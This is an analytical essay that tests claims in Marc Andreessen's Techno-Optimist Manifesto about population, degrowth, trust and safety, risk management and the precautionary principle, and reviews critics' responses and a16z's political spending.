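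### Is the population shrinking?

In October 2023 Andreessen wrote that "the total human population may already be shrinking". It was growing by about 70 million a year, with roughly 130 million births and 60 million deaths. For him to be right, the actual number of births would have to be less than half the estimate. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the population would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly by 2100.

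He is closer to the truth about the direction of population change. Worldwide, women now have about 2.2 children on average, down from about 5 in the 1960s, and more than half of countries are below the 2.1 or so needed to keep a population stable without immigration. The populations of China, Japan and Italy are already falling, while the United States and Canada have kept growing, largely through immigration.

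Birth rates have fallen mainly because people want smaller families and can have them. More children survive, more women have education and paid work, contraception is easier to get, and people marry later or not at all. Researchers disagree about how much each factor matters. Fertility has dropped below replacement in countries as different as Brazil, Thailand and India, and in most of them the decline did not depend on an elite wanting it.

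Andreessen forecasts that, with abundance, the population can "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more". So far, people have had fewer children as they have become richer, which is a problem for his forecast.

### The ultimate resource

Andreessen borrows his case for more people from Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). Simon accepted that a growing population causes shortages. But he argued that shortages raise prices, that higher prices give people a reason to look for solutions, and that a larger population has more minds to find them. The solutions, he wrote, usually leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened.

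In 1980 Simon made a bet with Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who expected population growth to exhaust resources. They chose five metals and agreed that Ehrlich would win if their inflation-adjusted prices had risen by 1990. The world's population grew by about 800 million, the prices fell, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was also lucky with the timing, since he would have lost in many other decades.

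The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso give the argument its modern form in *After the Spike* (2025). They focus less on metals than on ideas, which any number of people can use once someone has had them. A larger population also makes it worthwhile to develop things that few people need, such as a treatment for a rare disease. Spears and Geruso calculate that if the whole world had the birth rate of the United States, the population would fall from its peak to below 2 billion in about three centuries. They see little sign that the decline would stop by itself. Of 26 countries where women's lifetime births fell below 1.9 on average, none has returned to replacement level.

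They also answer the environmental case for fewer people by arguing that depopulation would come too late to help much, because the world has to cut its emissions within decades, when the population will still be near its peak. But they want a stable population, not 50 billion people, and they oppose any pressure on women to have children.

More people can also strain services in the short run. In 2024, 89 million people gained electricity, but the population grew so quickly that the number without it fell by only 11.5 million, according to SEforALL's *Tracking SDG7*. Andreessen's hopes for AI also weaken his case for a larger population, because progress will depend less on the number of people if machines supply as many new ideas as he expects. He would then need a different reason to want more people, such as the one Spears and Geruso also give, that a good life is worth having for the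 person who lives it.

### Who has wanted fewer people?

Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. He wanted governments to limit births, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. Famine on that scale never came, partly because of new crop varieties, but some governments did use compulsion. Indian officials sterilised millions of people in the mid-1970s, many against their will, and China enforced its one-child policy from 1980 to 2015. This history is the best evidence for Andreessen's charge, because educated people did campaign for smaller populations and officials caused a great deal of suffering trying to achieve them.

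The groups that campaign for fewer people today are small and favour voluntary measures. Population Matters, a British charity with the broadcaster David Attenborough as a patron, promotes family planning and smaller families. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children and probably comes closest to what Andreessen describes, though it opposes compulsion. A milder view has wider support; in 2019 more than 11,000 scientists signed a climate warning that called for the world to stabilise its population and, ideally, reduce it gradually.

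Degrowth writers mostly avoid discussing population. Hickel blames the ecological crisis on capitalism, "not humans as such", and Savin and van den Bergh cite critics who complain that degrowth studies ignore population. But there are some connections between degrowth and limiting population. The stable model run in *The Limits to Growth* needed a stable population, and Herman Daly, the economist who founded steady-state economics, supported tradable licences to have children. In its greenest scenario, the Canadian model in the Lancet review assumes that the population still grows, but more slowly.

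### "So trendy among our elites"

Andreessen says these ideas are fashionable among elites. Whether degrowth is popular among researchers depends on how one counts those who are agnostic about growth. Kallis and colleagues report that most scientists are either agnostic or inclined towards degrowth. A 2023 survey of 789 climate policy researchers by King, Savin and Drews found that 73% held one of these two positions, but more were agnostic than favoured degrowth. Savin and van den Bergh find that both experts and the public prefer green growth or agnosticism to degrowth when surveys offer all the options. In one survey of 1,250 Canadians, "sustainable degrowth" got the worst reaction of any term tested.

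Scientists worry more than the public about population growth. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 82% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought world population growth would be a major problem, compared with 59% of American adults. Worrying about growth is very different from wanting "more suffering and death", but Andreessen is right that elite and popular opinion differ on this question.

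The policymakers Andreessen complains about have not taken up either idea. Kallis and colleagues say that no country is pursuing a post-growth agenda. Many governments are trying to raise birth rates. By the UN's count, the share doing so rose from about a tenth in 1976 to more than a quarter by 2015. In Andreessen's industry, Elon Musk has warned for years that people are having too few children.

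## Trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management: is there a campaign against technology?

Degrowth writers want less growth and some people want slower AI development, but most of the other names in "The Enemy" are those of company departments, investment criteria or United Nations targets. It is odd to group the people who catch fraudsters on eBay with the Club of Rome. Andreessen says the campaign has lasted six decades, so it would have begun in about 1963, and he traces many of its ideas to Communism. The history of the twelve names is a fair test of both claims.

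| Name | Where it came from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Hans Carl von Carlowitz, a mining official in Saxony, writing on forestry; a UN commission gave it the modern meaning in 1987 | 1713 |
| Tech ethics | The mathematician Norbert Wiener's writing on automation and society | 1950 |
| Social responsibility | *Social Responsibilities of the Businessman*, by the American economist Howard Bowen | 1953 |
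| Risk management | American companies' insurance departments | 1950s |
| Stakeholder capitalism | A Stanford Research Institute memo ("stakeholder"), then Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum | 1963 and 1971 |
| Precautionary Principle | West German environmental law | Early 1970s |
| The limits of growth | The MIT report for the Club of Rome | 1972 |
| De-growth | The French philosopher André Gorz | 1972 |
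| Trust and safety | eBay and other online marketplaces | About 2000 |
| Existential risk | A paper by Nick Bostrom | 2002 |
| ESG | A UN initiative with about twenty banks, insurers and investors | 2004 |
| Sustainable Development Goals | The UN's member states | 2015 |

Four of the names are older than the supposed campaign, and another four date from about 2000 or later. The people behind them wanted very different things. Carlowitz worried that Saxony's mines would run out of timber. American companies took up risk management partly because it was cheaper than insuring everything. The financial firms behind the 2004 ESG report, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, argued that companies that handled environmental, social and governance issues well would be worth more to shareholders. Bostrom was a leading transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will let people overcome their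 biological limits.

Degrowth, the limits of growth and the strictest version of the precautionary principle fit Andreessen's description reasonably well. Existential risk partly fits, because many people who use the term want to slow AI.

The claim is more plausible if "campaign" means a change of mood. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, an attack on pesticides, came out in 1962, and within a decade or so rich countries had passed most of their main environmental laws. Growth in US output per hour then fell from nearly 3% a year before 1973 to about 1.5% over the next two decades. Economists still argue about why, and regulation is only one possible cause. But some of the rules clearly slow building. Noah Smith, an economics writer who endorsed the manifesto, complains in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* about the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which lets opponents delay a project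 in court for years even if it already meets every environmental standard.

### Did the ideas come from Communism?

Andreessen has a case that degrowth has Communist roots, since Gorz came out of the Marxist left and the Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito now argues for "degrowth communism". But Bowen wrote his book on "social responsibility" for a series on Christian ethics sponsored by the Federal Council of Churches. In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman, one of the manifesto's "patron saints", wrote that businessmen who talked about social responsibility were preaching "pure and unadulterated socialism". He meant that an executive who spends shareholders' money on social aims is in effect taxing them and doing a government's job. That objection is about who should make such decisions, so it doesn't show that the idea came from Communism.

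Communist governments pursued heavy industry and nuclear power with very little precaution. Andreessen himself cites the Aral Sea, which the Soviets largely drained to irrigate cotton, as proof that the USSR treated nature worse than the United States did. This record makes communism an unlikely source for the idea of sustainability.

Andreessen also uses these labels loosely. He told Ross Douthat in the interview *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* that the young people who turned against capitalism during Bernie Sanders's rise had become "some version of radical Marxist". The phrase "demoralization campaign" may draw on Yuri Bezmenov, a Soviet defector who said in the 1980s that the KGB had spent decades demoralising Western societies, though Andreessen does not mention him.

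### What the departments do

Trust and safety staff write and enforce a platform's rules. Software compares uploaded pictures with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Other programs flag likely spam, scams and threats, and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases. In 2023 the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation reports received more than 36 million, nearly all from online companies.

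Tech ethicists review products, often before launch, and test whether the products treat different users fairly. For example, in the well-known study *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They found error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A company would normally want to know about such errors before selling the product.

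Risk managers estimate how likely each danger is and how much harm it could do, then decide whether to prevent it, insure against it or live with it. Silicon Valley Bank, where many start-ups kept their money, managed risk poorly. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. In March 2023, seven months before the manifesto, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed.

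Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* drew the same lesson from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then on trial for fraud. It added that a16z has a written code of ethics and that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which employed a large trust and safety staff. Axios guessed that he puts the twelve names in quotation marks because he thinks they are fine ideas that people have taken too far. That view is more defensible than the one he states, and there is some evidence for it.

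### Have they gone too far?

The most serious complaint about trust and safety is censorship. In October 2020 Twitter stopped users from sharing a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter's chief executive later called the decision a mistake. For several months in 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that the Covid virus was man-made, a possibility that US intelligence agencies were soon investigating. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2024 that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed his company to take down posts about Covid.

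Moderators also make many ordinary errors. Meta said in January 2025 that it had been removing millions of items a day, less than 1% of what people posted, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

Practitioners reply that they mostly deal with fraud, spam and abuse, and that disputes over political speech are a small part of the job. Dave Karpf, who teaches digital politics at George Washington University, defends them in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* He calls them technological pragmatists, who ask how a product works in practice and what people are likely to do with it. He notes that many of the villains on Andreessen's list are tech workers employed by Silicon Valley companies. These points don't excuse the laptop decision, but they do make "against technology" a poor description of people whose job is to keep a website usable.

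Critics usually accuse tech ethics and risk management of box-ticking. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations had begun to manage risks to their own reputations instead of the dangers they were supposed to address. Google damaged the reputation of ethics boards in 2019, when it announced an outside council on AI and dissolved it little more than a week later.

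Compliance costs, which weigh most on small firms, can also drive products off the market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues concluded that the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, drove about a third of the available apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps were no loss, but others were probably useful.

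Safety work can also speed up a technology's adoption. In a reply to Noah Smith, Karpf argues that self-driving car companies that lie to regulators about accidents create distrust, which slows adoption for everyone. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is an example. Two weeks before the manifesto appeared, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing it of withholding part of the video. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

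### What has happened to this work since 2023

Some companies were cutting their ethics and safety teams before Andreessen published the manifesto. Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams in March 2023, and Australia's online safety regulator reported that Twitter, since renamed X, had lost 30% of its trust and safety staff after Elon Musk bought it.

The biggest change came on 7 January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users. It also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and stopped using automated filters to look for minor violations. Zuckerberg admitted that the company would catch "less bad stuff". That spring Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter. Violent and graphic material rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people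 viewed on Facebook to about 0.09%, and bullying rose slightly. These figures suggest that much of the earlier enforcement was unnecessary. But they come from Meta itself, and posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations.

The US government has gone further than the companies. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it held responsible for censoring Americans. In December, Reuters reported that the department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or online safety, and to refuse anyone complicit in censorship. Later that month it barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner behind the EU's law on online platforms. Alice Hunsberger, who has worked in trust and safety at several technology companies, told NPR she was alarmed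 to see the work confused with censorship. Andreessen lists "speech control" among his enemies, and a government that turns people away for their part in decisions about speech could be accused of it too.

The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act now require large platforms to assess risks and deal with illegal material, so a global company cannot simply close its trust and safety department.

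Andreessen has not softened. In November 2025 Pope Leo XIV wrote on X that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in divine creation, and asked people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment. Andreessen responded with a mocking meme, which he deleted after many people objected. Since the Pope had praised invention, it is hard to see what a techno-optimist would object to except the ethics. A few months later, *Marc Andreessen's Dangerously Unexamined Life* (Futrelle, 2026) reported that Andreessen had told a podcast he engages in "zero" introspection, or as little as he can.

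### The precautionary principle

Andreessen says the Precautionary Principle would have stopped nearly all progress since fire, but whether that is true depends on the version. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 Earth Summit. It says that where the threatened damage is "serious or irreversible", uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures to prevent it. It does not require bans, and a government that follows it can still weigh costs against benefits.

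The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists and activists, puts the burden of proof on the innovator. This strong version of the precautionary principle would have required proof that fire was safe, which nobody could have given.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection that a rule against taking any unproven risk forbids every option, including doing nothing, because inaction has dangers too. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, Pethokoukis writes that the burden of proof should fall on the "defender of stasis". That works for most inventions, because people can withdraw a bad product, but it works much less well when the damage is permanent.

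The history does not support Andreessen's claim that the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. The principle comes from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "the principle of taking care in advance". West German officials developed it in the early 1970s, and the country's 1974 law on air pollution and noise required industrial plants to take precautions against harm. The principle entered international agreements in the 1980s through efforts to clean up the North Sea.

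Precaution was linked to nuclear power earlier, but in a law that also set out to promote nuclear energy. West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 made precaution against damage a condition for licensing a reactor. In 1978 the country's constitutional court upheld the legal basis for a new type of reactor, ruling that citizens had to accept a small remaining risk. France wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005 while getting most of its electricity from nuclear plants.

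US utilities were cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before most English speakers had heard of the precautionary principle. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast, while interest rates and building costs were rising. Regulation contributed to those costs. American rules require radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", and nuclear supporters complain that regulators can always ask for a slightly lower dose. Ezra Klein agrees that nuclear regulation has been too heavy-handed, but points out in his column *The Reactionary Futurism of Marc Andreessen* (2023) that nuclear power has had similar trouble in countries with very different regulators.

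Andreessen has good evidence that avoiding nuclear power does harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less heating, and *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell and colleagues, estimates that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. The data covered only the 21 largest cities, with 28% of the population. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, while local officials attribute more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its aftermath.

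Germany closed its reactors in stages between 2011 and 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha calculated in 2019 that coal plants had replaced much of the lost power, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Such figures depend on a model of what would have happened without the closures and on estimates of how deadly small amounts of pollution are. Even with a large error, the closures would still appear to have done more harm than they prevented. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971 by replacing dirtier fuels.

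In these cases, officials applied caution to only one side of a choice. If they had weighed the danger from coal and cold homes as carefully as the danger from radiation, they would have had good reason to keep most of the reactors running, and Principle 15 would have allowed it.

Caution has also saved lives. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. In *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?* (2025), the physicist Mark Buchanan gives overfishing, microplastics and the chemicals in non-stick pans as other examples of problems created by technology. He argues that every new technology has effects its inventors did not foresee, because they work from simplified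 models of the world, and that society should allow time to find these effects.

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a review of 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four were in fact false. That is reassuring about warnings that people can check, but the review cannot measure how many useful things were never built.

### How readers answered the list

Karpf mainly objects to the idea that techno-optimists are rebels. He writes that technological optimism has been "the dominant paradigm" for his whole adult life, with magazine covers for founders, low taxes for investors and little action against monopolies. If the public has soured on the industry, he thinks the people who ran it should ask themselves why. Neil Chilson, by contrast, thinks much of America's intellectual and political class is deeply pessimistic. In *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, he takes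 the angry reviews as a sign that the manifesto is working. They may both be right, since optimists can have most of the money even if most columnists are pessimists. But the angry reviews may not be evidence of pessimism, because people who find their profession on a list of enemies will be annoyed whatever they think of technology.

Axios wrote that Andreessen would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped before the list, and Mint's *The techno-optimist's agenda must heed the consequences too* also complained that he undermined his own cause. Klein expected contempt for so much of society to turn people against growth, and described trust as "the most essential technology of all". He called the outlook "reactionary futurism" because it combines a gloomy view of modern society with a dazzling picture of the future. In Washington, at least, the list does not seem to have reduced Andreessen's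 influence much, since the government now treats content moderation much as he does.

Pethokoukis, who said he had yet to find a word in the manifesto to disagree with, accuses its critics of not knowing basic economics. He quotes a Gizmodo writer who dismissed as libertarian the claim that productivity growth drives wages and living standards. He is right that this claim is textbook economics. But his argument defends the manifesto's sections on markets and technology, and someone could accept all of it and still see a need for risk management.

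Smith agrees that degrowth belongs on Andreessen's list of enemies, but would take off statism, bureaucracy and monopolies. Government money helped create the internet and the Covid vaccines, a competent bureaucracy could approve projects faster than the courts do, and researchers at Bell Labs, part of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor. Andreessen himself worked on Mosaic at a supercomputing centre that the US government funded, as The Conversation recounts.

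Smith also defends sustainability, with the example of a band of people who live on fruit. They learn to cook and eat the seeds and are better fed for a while, but then no new trees grow. They could stop eating the seeds or learn to plant an orchard. Smith prefers the orchard, which is what he means by sustainability. Buchanan made a related point in *Nature Physics* in 2024, describing work on safer plastics and recycling as the kind of progress an optimist should want.

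The political scientist Henry Farrell called the manifesto a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress", after the early Christian statement of belief. The economist Joshua Gans argues that a creed might be bad for technology, because people improve things when they are dissatisfied with them. Andreessen, he writes, helped invent the web browser because the internet was so clumsy to use. If everyone believed in technology as it stood, they would have fewer reasons to fix it.

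Levin (2024), writing in The New Atlantis, likes Andreessen's refusal to despair, but thinks he sometimes mistakes the deepest roots of the problem.

### Marinetti and the money

Earlier in the manifesto, Andreessen paraphrases "a manifesto of a different time and place" without naming it. The source is the *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Marinetti wrote that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces, and Andreessen changed "poetry" to "technology". In the same text, Marinetti glorified war, promised to destroy museums and libraries, and declared contempt for women. Ten years later he helped write the founding manifesto of Italian Fascism. VentureBeat reported that the technologist Tom Coates was horrified by Andreessen's choice of source.

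*‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (Current Affairs, 2023) connects Marinetti with the manifesto's "supermen" and "conquerors", but those words are not in the passage Andreessen borrowed from him. Andreessen also lists authoritarianism among his enemies and praises liberal democracy, so the borrowing is poor evidence that he is a fascist. It does show a taste for the language of conquest, and he must have known the words were Marinetti's, because Marinetti is on his list of patron saints.

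The charge of self-interest is more substantial. 404 Media objected that leaving decisions about technology to markets favours venture capitalists like Andreessen. In *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* (2023), Karpf gives examples from a16z's investments. One is Civitai, a marketplace for AI models whose users could offer payment for fake pornography of real people. Another is Axie Infinity, an online game that sold players the hope of earning cryptocurrency and left thousands of people in the Philippines worse off. Trust and safety staff and risk managers work to prevent such harms, so an investor in these companies has a financial reason to dislike them.

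Two months after the manifesto, Horowitz announced that a16z would back political candidates who supported its view of technology and oppose those who did not. In 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against politicians who favour stricter AI rules. In his June essay, Andreessen asked who stood to profit, and by that standard he is a Bootlegger too, though he may well believe what he says.
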